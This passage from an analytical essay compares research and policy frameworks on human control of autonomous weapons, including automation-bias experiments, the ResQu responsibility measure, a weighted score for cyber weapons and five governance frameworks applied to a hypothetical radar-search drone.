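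On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles in this war, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties.

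The crew that fired on the Tornado was "in the loop" by any definition. It had the authority to hold fire, but not the information or practice it needed to doubt the classification. Accident inquiries can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates cases where a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. Experiments can count both the false alarms that crews act on and those they ignore.

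### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, several hundred participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decisions. They did so in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants weren't trained operators and no lives were at stake, so the result shows a tendency but doesn't show how often people in a headquarters would defer to a machine.

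Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, but its results give a commander reason to test operators after a short familiarisation course instead of assuming the course has made them more careful.

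### Is the function any one person's to perform?

These experiments treat the person and the machine as separate, with one advising and the other deciding. Bode (2025) rejects this separation in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that when people work with AI systems, their interaction produces a "distributed agency" that nobody can understand by examining either side alone.

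She argues that handing a task to a machine changes the work left to people. A person who used to search for targets now watches a machine search, and people are notoriously bad at keeping watch. The common military plan to give people and machines the tasks each does best doesn't account for this change, because it assumes that their strengths and weaknesses stay the same after the work is divided.

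The machine's output also shapes what the person can decide. Software can find patterns in more data than any staff could read, but it may omit the context that explains people's behaviour. An officer who sees only the output chooses among options that programmers, data analysts and the software have already narrowed. Time pressure narrows them further, and Bode notes that air-defence operators may have only seconds to decide. In a large operation, many people use many connected systems, so no single commander makes the whole decision.

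The radar search works this way even on a small scale. Analysts decide which signals count as military, the software picks a radar, and a display designer decides what the duty officer sees about it. If the display leaves out the distance to the village, the officer's approval doesn't include a judgement about the village, even if the orders require one.

One reply is that command has always been spread across people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, note that commanders rely heavily on their staff to process information and recommend actions. They think briefings, exercises and rules of engagement still give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. These practices can fail even when no autonomous device is involved. In 2015, US forces bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after poor intelligence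 and communication led them to mistake it for a Taliban target.

So sharing agency among many people is not new, and it doesn't relieve the commander of the retained functions, though the commander may perform one by ensuring that others carry it out. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a building is on the target list and what the officer left out, and may be unable to get a useful explanation from software. Bode's argument is therefore strongest where nobody in the chain can reconstruct how the options were narrowed.

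Bode wants armed forces to preserve human agency. She recommends that they place their uses of AI on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency and decide which are acceptable. She suggests, for instance, that machine agency may be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets. However, she gives no method for placing a use on the spectrum, so two assessors could put the same one at opposite ends.

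### The human share as a number

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a method for measuring "causal responsibility", a person's actual contribution to outcomes, as distinct from the duties assigned to that person. Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about a result. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

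Suppose an automated aid recommends either attacking or holding fire, and a person makes the final choice. Call the recommendation Y and the outcome Z. The human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the recommendation. The human share is 0 when the recommendation always determines the outcome, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 when the outcome is independent of the recommendation, leaving all of it. The general version of the formula also accounts for the data the automation collected and its analysis of them.

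For example, suppose half of all cases end in an attack, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Suppose also that the operator departs from the recommendation in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. The remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is 0.29. If the operator departs in 20 per cent of cases, the share is 0.72. The share rises steeply at first because even rare departures make the outcome much harder to predict.

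Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator makes the final decision. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how well the weapon classifies, and has separate information about each object. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well each side can tell targets from non-targets, which is measured by a standard statistic called sensitivity. If the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero.

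An operator's share in this calculation is low because a rational operator with poor information should follow a much better machine, not because the operator is lazy. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, since it may blame someone for outcomes they hardly influence. The share is larger when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently. For example, an operator who considers a wrongful attack far worse than the designers did has reason to overrule even an accurate weapon.

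### Would random disagreement score just as well?

The formula measures how much the outcome varies independently of the aid, and counts all of that variation as the person's contribution, whether or not the person was right. The invented operators in the table all use an aid that is correct in 80 per cent of cases, with its mistakes split equally between wrongful attacks and missed targets.

| Operator's behaviour | Human share | Correct decisions |
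|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 80% |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 0.72 | 100% |
| Overrules it in a random 20% of cases | 0.72 | 68% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 20% |

An excellent operator and a careless one can have the same share, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin has the highest. Douer and Meyer exclude such behaviour from their weapon example by assuming a rational operator. An assessor who calculates the share from real decisions can't assume this, so must also report how accurate the decisions were.

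Someone who does the job well can also have a low share. Suppose the duty officer checks every radar against an independent picture of the village, and the aircraft has chosen correctly each time. The officer lets every attack proceed, so the measured share is zero, the same as for an officer who was asleep. An exercise with planted errors would distinguish the two, because only the attentive officer would stop the bad attacks.

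The bigger limitation for a commander is that the formula counts only what varies from case to case. The commander in the radar search sets the boundary, the hours and the class of target once, before take-off. If the aircraft then makes every choice within those limits, the commander's share of the variation during the mission is zero, even though moving the boundary might have saved the village. An assessor could include these decisions by comparing many missions with different limits, but armed forces rarely have that many comparable missions. ResQu is therefore better at measuring a commander's share in functions such as approving and cancelling attacks than in setting the purpose and limits.

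Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that their model assumes the people and the system behave consistently over time, and that it ignores how long a decision takes. Learning or tiredness can therefore distort the score, and an operator who must approve each attack may get the same share as one who can only veto it. The difference between approving and vetoing could be decisive for a Patriot crew with one minute to act.

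### What people did in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. They saw items displayed as rectangles and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. An automated classifier advised them with a red or green light.

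The experimenters made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap between good and defective items. Each student worked with two classifiers, one correct 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. They made 100 decisions with each, the first 50 for practice. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

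| Student's task | Classifier | Best human share, according to the model | Average measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The measured shares followed the predicted pattern, with one large exception. Students with the harder task and the better classifier should have left nearly everything to the classifier, but they contributed almost four times the model's recommended share. They also did worse than the classifier would have done alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to the students overestimating their own ability.

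These students resisted good advice, the opposite of the automation bias in Holbrook's experiments, where people deferred to worthless advice. The settings differ too much to identify the cause, though the students did get feedback after every decision and could watch the classifier's record build up. For a commander, the two results together mean that an operator's readiness to overrule a device is not evidence of good supervision and may make outcomes worse.

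The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. They rated it lower with the better classifier, and the pattern of their ratings closely matched the measured shares. An assessor could therefore learn something by asking operators how much they rely on a device, at least after simple tasks with immediate feedback. In war, however, an operator may never find out whether the software identified a target correctly.

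How designers describe the operator's job also affects how much the operator contributes. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, ran a similar detection task with 400 participants. People tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them. A person "on the loop" may therefore contribute less than one "in the loop", even with the same information and power to intervene. Saad and Meyer adapted the ResQu model to include this effect, and the new version generally matched participants' behaviour.

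These studies are good evidence that a person's formal role is a poor guide to their influence. But none of the participants was a soldier deciding whether to kill, so a commander can't use figures from students' decisions about rectangles to estimate a military operator's share.

### Judging a single decision

An inquiry after a disaster usually examines one decision, not an average. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further scores for cases in which a person selected the action. They open with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk system. Whether the staff deserved blame depends partly on how many false warnings the system produced.

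One of the new scores measures where the person's information came from. An analyst estimates what the person should have believed from the system's data alone, from their own observations alone, and from both together. If the combined belief matches the one based on the system's data, the person's own observations added nothing and the score is 0. If it matches the one based on their own observations, the score is 1. A duty officer with no view of the village except the aircraft's report would score 0, so the inquiry should look at whoever left the officer without a second source.

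The other score measures how reasonable the action was. The analyst calculates the expected benefit of each option, given what the person knew at the time, and compares the chosen option with the best one. The best option scores 1, and the score falls quickly as the chosen option gets worse. This partly fixes the weakness shown by the coin-tosser example, because someone who overrules well-founded advice at random will score badly when it matters.

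But the score also depends on the scale the analyst uses for benefits. An option one point worse than the best scores about 0.37. If the analyst multiplies every benefit by three, the same option scores about 0.05. Two honest experts using different scales could reach very different scores for the same decision. The score is useful for comparing decisions on one agreed scale, but it would be unsafe to punish an officer because of it.

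### A weighted score for cyber weapons

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that rates the arrangements around a device instead of the person's behaviour. It applies to state cyber weapons that select their own targets and actions without a person approving each attack. An assessor scores five dimensions from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

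| Dimension | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment | The state has analysed its behaviour in all the conditions of deployment |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state cannot tell how the system selects targets | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | No means of aborting exists | A designated operator can abort at any time |
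| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as it becomes visible | Hours or more remain in which to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | A body outside the unit can review a complete log |

Intermediate scores are possible. Override gets 0.5, for example, if the order to abort depends on a channel that may not be available.

The pass mark rises with the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. To set it, Nayak and colleagues imagine a borderline system that scores exactly this probability on every dimension except Override. Its Override score is 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. They choose 15 for R, which gives 0.93. The pass mark is the borderline system's weighted total:

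pass mark = 0.70 × (probability that the target is civilian) + 0.30 × 0.93

If that probability is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875. For a target that is certainly civilian, it is 0.98. They scored eleven past cyber operations, and all fell short. The highest score was 0.66, for Volt Typhoon, a long-running Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91.

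A weapon with no means of override scores 0.70 if it gets full marks on the other four dimensions, which fails when the pass mark is 0.875. But the pass mark falls to 0.70 when the probability of a civilian target is 0.60, so the weapon passes at that probability or below.

Nayak and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of a system that scores 0.60 on Override and 1 on everything else. Its total of 0.88 clears the pass mark of 0.875, although its Override score is far below the 0.93 they require. They conclude that passing doesn't certify compliance, and that an assessor must also check each dimension against its own minimum. A system that meets every minimum also reaches the pass mark, so the total adds nothing to the decision.

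A strength can sometimes reasonably compensate for a weakness. The CAPTOR mine had no supervisor, but it lay where no civilians went, which reduced the harm that a missing stop order could cause. However, a summed score lets any strength offset any weakness. A perfect log adds 0.10 even if nobody can stop the weapon, although a log can only help investigators afterwards. An assessor should accept a substitute only if it reduces the risk that the missing function was meant to control.

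Under the pass mark, enough control could also permit an attack on civilians. The mark never rises above 0.98, so a system with a perfect score of 1 passes even when the target is a hospital. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects however good the attacker's control is. Lawfulness therefore needs a separate test before anyone adds up the score. The ratio of 15 is another fixed rate for weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and Nayak and colleagues note that no court has adopted it.

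Nayak and colleagues call the weights and threshold values illustrative, and propose that a panel of lawyers, AI governance specialists and military experts set better ones. In the meantime, they had three separate instances of a language model score the same cases from short summaries. The three sets of scores were close to each other, and lower than the researchers' own for every past operation. But the hypothetical system also scored only 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark, and Nayak and colleagues accept that the exercise therefore did not confirm their one example of a compliant system.

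The low scores for past operations should also be read with caution. Where public reports don't cover a dimension, the scoring rules assign the lower value. This seems to favour the negative finding, since missing information makes a system more likely to fail the assessment, though Nayak and colleagues say it does the opposite. Secret programmes may have had controls that outsiders don't know about.

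Even with better weights, the score wouldn't show whether anyone performs the function. The override dimension measures whether an operator can abort an attack, not whether the operator notices that it should stop. The Patriot crew would have scored well on it because they could have held fire. To find out what people will do, an assessor still has to plant errors in an exercise and count how many the operators catch and how many sound recommendations they reject.

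## Do the frameworks reach the same verdict on the same device?

An exercise can show whether people catch planted errors, but an assessor must first know which functions to test and what counts as failing, and the frameworks differ on both. Five of them can be applied to the radar search side by side: Devitt's proposed advance control directive, the conditions Sharkey wrote for ICRAC, Kwik's five parts of human control, the thirteen dimensions of risk that Stumborg and colleagues compiled for CNA, and the Geneva elements in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS.

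A careless search would fail almost any test, so suppose the commander has prepared well. The aircraft may make at most four attacks, it recognises air-defence radars reliably in trials, and its weapons switch themselves off after two hours. The village is still at the edge of the area. In one version, the radio link works, an observer watches the village, and a duty officer has 90 seconds to stop each attack. In the other, the commander expects the enemy to jam the link for the whole flight and lets the aircraft attack anyway.

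### Which functions does each framework cover?

None of the five frameworks uses the list of seven retained functions, so every entry in the table is an inference. "Can check" means the text requires something an assessor could observe and judge, such as a written limit or a working stop order. "Names" means the text mentions the function but someone else must set the standard.

| Retained function | Devitt | Sharkey | Kwik | Stumborg and colleagues | Geneva draft |
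|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose | Can check | Omits | Names | Names | Omits |
| Set the limits | Can check | Omits | Can check | Can check | Can check |
| Choose a suitable device | Names | Omits | Names | Can check | Can check |
| Judge lawfulness | Names | Can check | Names | Can check in part | Names |
| Monitor | Names | Can check | Names | Can check | Omits |
| Intervene | Names | Can check | Can check | Can check | Can check |
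| Account for the result | Can check | Omits | Names | Can check | Can check |

Purpose gets the least attention. Only Devitt has the commander write it down where an assessor could later compare it with what the aircraft did. Sharkey wants the operator to consider whether an attack is necessary, which is hard to do without knowing its purpose, but he doesn't make anyone responsible for stating that purpose.

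The Geneva draft calls for understandable displays and for measures against automation bias. Both would help someone who is watching the aircraft, but the draft doesn't require anyone to watch. An assessor who relied on it alone could pass a headquarters where nobody monitors an excellent display.

### The verdicts

| Framework | Link works | Link jammed | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Stated for each class of weapon; inferred that the aircraft belongs to it |
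| Devitt | Acceptable under ordinary supervision | Not yet acceptable | Inferred |
| Kwik | Acceptable | Open | Inferred, though he states that the dispute over live links is open |
| Stumborg and colleagues | The commander may launch | The commander may launch, but accepts more risk | Inferred from their stated rule that commanders reduce or accept risks |
| Geneva draft | Acceptable | Doubtful | Inferred |

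Sharkey rejects any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, which describes the aircraft when the link is jammed. He also rejects any weapon that attacks unless a person vetoes the attack, which describes the aircraft when the link works. Ninety seconds might be enough to check a single radar, but he makes no exception for longer veto periods.

Making the duty officer approve each radar as a target wouldn't satisfy Sharkey either. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. To meet Sharkey's standard, the aircraft would have to offer several radars and leave the choice to someone with time to deliberate. Even then, he warns against ranking them, because a busy officer will tend to accept the top one.

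With a working link, the other four frameworks allow the search. Devitt designed the directive for periods when people can't intervene, so ordinary command applies in this version and the directive is a backup. The commander has also met Kwik's main demands by understanding the aircraft and the area, choosing the weapon deliberately, limiting it and keeping a live link. The limits on target type, time, area and number of attacks match those in the Geneva draft, and an air-defence radar is a military object.

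These four differ when the link is jammed. Devitt lists less controversial uses of a directive, including robots that look for trapped miners and smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She chose them because the surroundings are more certain and unintended harm is less likely. The radar search has a similar target to the torpedo's, but its surroundings are less certain because a mobile radar may drive up to the village. Until the directive covers that event, the commander hasn't authorised what the aircraft may do. Even a complete directive would only record why the mission is justified. Devitt says a weapon ought to have a directive if its use is justified, but she leaves the justification itself to others.

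The Geneva draft lets a weapon switch itself off instead of requiring that people be able to deactivate it, so the jammed link doesn't break that rule. But the draft also prohibits using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Although the commander can anticipate what a munition will do to a radar, probably no one can predict who will be standing beside the radar two hours later.

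A device cannot fail CNA's list, because Stumborg and colleagues let commanders accept the risks it reveals. Two hours without observing the village may well invalidate the planning, but one commander could shorten the mission while another, with the same answers, could launch anyway.

### When must someone judge the attack?

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Sharkey wants the commander or operator to understand the target area "at the time of initiating a specific attack". Article 36 similarly demanded control over individual attacks. Before take-off, the commander does not know which radars the aircraft will attack, and so can hardly meet either demand.

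Sharkey and Devitt both hold that the use of force calls for slow deliberation. Sharkey concludes that people need enough time for it during the attack, but Devitt expects war to move too fast for that. She argues that training can speed up the use of a rule of thumb but not careful reflection, so people should make the judgement before launch.

In the radar search, it would make sense to divide the decisions by how quickly the relevant facts change. The commander can decide early whether this type of radar is worth attacking, because the answer will probably stay the same all afternoon. Whether anyone is near the radar has to be decided late, unless the commander makes sure that the answer can't change.

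Devitt must also explain how someone can be responsible for an event hours after their last decision. She compares the commander to a person who plants a garden and feels responsible for its success at harvest six months later. But a gardener can water and weed in the meantime. One of Devitt's own conditions for moral responsibility is the capacity to act during events that involve ethical risk, and the commander of a jammed aircraft has lost that capacity. She could answer that signing the directive is the relevant act, but this answer works only for events the directive covers.

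The Geneva draft requires a human legal assessment but does not specify when, so delegations can read it either way. When the group adopted its final report, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript.

### Can tighter limits replace the ability to abort?

Sharkey treats a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack as necessary, and no boundary or time limit makes up for its absence. Kwik found his sources split on whether a live link is required. Thompson Chengeta wrote that "humans must participate in decision-making in real time", while the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven are among those who object to making such a link a strict legal requirement. Van den Boogaard and Roorda, whom Kwik also draws on, distinguish "positive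 control", the capacity to abort or redirect a weapon after launch, from "procedural control", the limits set beforehand.

Some invented figures show how a shorter search could stand in for supervision. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance that villagers come close to a radar the aircraft is about to attack. Over two hours, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. If the duty officer would stop four in five such attacks, the chance of an attack going ahead near villagers falls to just over 2 per cent. Limiting the search to twenty minutes without supervision gives a chance of about 2 per cent, so it protects the villagers about as well.

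The calculation holds only if the chance stays at 1 per cent throughout, and a commander would have to estimate that figure. If fighting starts nearby and the whole village flees towards the radars, the chance might jump to 50 per cent within minutes. A time limit set that morning would not change in response, while a duty officer with an observer's report could react. Limits can therefore replace the ability to abort where the commander understands the dangers and they change slowly, but they are a poor substitute where people may move suddenly. A shorter search also finds fewer radars, which leaves the helicopter in more danger.

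### Who weighs the harm when the scene changes?

Suppose that after ninety minutes a mobile radar stops beside the village school. If the link is working, Sharkey would have the commander or operator weigh the likely side effects on the spot. Kwik separates the person who decides to deploy the weapon from the operator who supervises it, and notes that several of his sources want the operator to have the interface, information and time to make an informed decision. In the radar search the operator is the duty officer, who may see the school clearly but not know how much the helicopter's crossing matters. Judging proportionality requires knowing both, so the commander would have to explain the purpose of the search to the duty officer or be available to decide.

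Devitt notes that commanders are legally expected to decide for themselves what is proportionate, although courts have developed the standard of a reasonable military commander. She accepts that a commander's attitude to risk will affect what the device may do. Given the same facts, one commander's aircraft might therefore hold fire near the school while another's might attack. This happens with human subordinates too, but a pilot who thought the order excessive could refuse it.

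Under CNA's dimension on protected people and objects, Stumborg and colleagues want the device to identify both and not *intentionally* harm them unlawfully. The aircraft would be aiming at the radar, so any harm to the school would be incidental, and software could pass this test without anyone weighing that harm. Another CNA dimension calls for human judgement, particularly over the use of force. The Geneva draft assigns the legal assessment to "a human" within a responsible chain of command, who could be a lawyer at headquarters that morning.

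When the link is jammed, no one can reconsider the attack under any of these frameworks. Sharkey avoids the problem by ruling out the mission. Under the other frameworks, the outcome depends on whatever rule the commander set beforehand for radars that move.

### Is the device or the organisation under assessment?

Suppose the aircraft attacks a civilian airport's radar because analysts loaded an out-of-date signal library. Sharkey focuses on the person and the weapon at the time of the attack, so an assessor applying his conditions would find the mistake only if the duty officer had noticed it. Kwik deliberately limits his framework to the operational phase, though he acknowledges that many of its demands depend on earlier decisions about design and procurement, and that some writers would include those stages. An assessor using his framework could find that the commander didn't understand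 the library, but would have no test for the people who compiled it.

CNA's list goes further back, since the records that Stumborg and colleagues ask for would let an investigator trace the library to its source. Under the Geneva draft, states should test the weapon, train its users and investigate incidents. Australia's controls, which Devitt describes, are an example of a wider system. They run from law and design, through testing, strategic guidance and the decision to deploy, to the targeting rules for a particular use.

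This affects who gets the blame. Devitt distinguishes soldiers who knowingly do wrong from "cooked apples", who have so little awareness or ability to act within a decision system that they aren't responsible for its results. A duty officer who has a stop order but no view of the village may be a cooked apple. An assessment that covered only the operator and the aircraft would record that the officer failed to intervene. Assessors who covered the organisation would also ask who left the officer unable to see the village.

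### Changing one fact at a time

The table starts from the version with the jammed link and changes a single fact in each row. All the entries are inferences.

| Change | Verdicts that move | Verdicts that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Half the area, with the village still at its edge | None | All five |
| Twenty minutes instead of two hours | Devitt and the Geneva draft move towards acceptable; Kwik does too, unless a live link is essential | Sharkey; Stumborg and colleagues |
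| No civilians nearby | The same three become acceptable, with the same reservation about Kwik | Sharkey; Stumborg and colleagues |
| People as targets | Devitt and the Geneva draft become unacceptable; Kwik moves towards unacceptable | Sharkey; Stumborg and colleagues |

A smaller area is of limited help. Halving it may halve the number of radars the aircraft meets, but one can still be parked beside the school. The commander would do better to keep the area the same size and move it away from the village. Shortening the period does address the risk to the school, because the last survey of the village is still recent when the aircraft attacks.

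Removing the civilians settles most of the remaining doubts, provided they can't return within two hours. Sharkey would still object, since he rejects the class of weapon wherever it operates. His objection is hard to defend for a search over empty desert, where the operator's deliberation would protect hardly anyone, but easier to defend as a rule for all weapons, because a commander may be wrong that the desert is empty.

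Targeting people, such as any armed fighters in the area, has the opposite effect. A radar that stops transmitting drops off the aircraft's target list, but a fighter who surrenders or is wounded is protected by law and may look much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. Planners who followed Devitt would have to foresee every way that might happen. Commanders applying Kwik could still forbid particular attacks, but would struggle to predict the results. Under CNA's list, the commander would have many more risks to accept, but the list still wouldn't prohibit anything.

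The Geneva draft restricts these weapons to military objects, which on a plain reading excludes people, so this change makes the search unacceptable even with a working link. The restriction had disappeared by July 2026, and without it the verdict depends on the general rules about attacks. Stop Killer Robots wants an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Before the Review Conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain such weapons unless states prohibit them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

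Changes in the facts don't alter the verdict under the strictest framework, Sharkey's, or the most permissive, that of Stumborg and colleagues. The class of weapon determines the verdict under Sharkey's framework, while Stumborg and colleagues leave the decision to the commander. The facts do affect how many risks a commander using CNA's list has to accept, and a superior could refuse to let a junior officer accept too many.

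### Which framework for which job?

CNA's list is the best of the five for design, because engineers can turn its questions into requirements. Stumborg and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon keep one authoritative version and publish as much of it as possible. Weapons programmes could then work from the same questions, and outsiders could see which questions a programme had dropped.

Kwik would help a commander most with the decision to deploy, because he organises everything around that decision and puts the steps in order. If the link to the aircraft may fail, the commander should add a directive of the kind Devitt proposes, which records what the aircraft may do when nobody can reach it. Neither Kwik nor Devitt says how much risk to the village is acceptable.

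None of the five frameworks is a complete method of legal review. Reviewers could begin with the prohibitions in the Geneva draft, which cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. They could then use Sharkey's conditions to test whether the controls give an operator time to deliberate. They would do better to treat his rejection of whole classes of weapon as a proposal for new law, since even the ICRC doesn't read existing law as requiring a person to approve every strike.

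The Geneva elements are the natural starting point for a treaty. Before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, described them as a possible basis for negotiations. Drafters would still have to decide how much of the text should bind commanders. Under the December draft, using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "is prohibited", but limits on time, area and number of attacks are only among the measures that states "should" ensure. A commander could comply with the prohibition in good faith and still disagree with an assessor about whether two hours is too long to operate the device beside a village.
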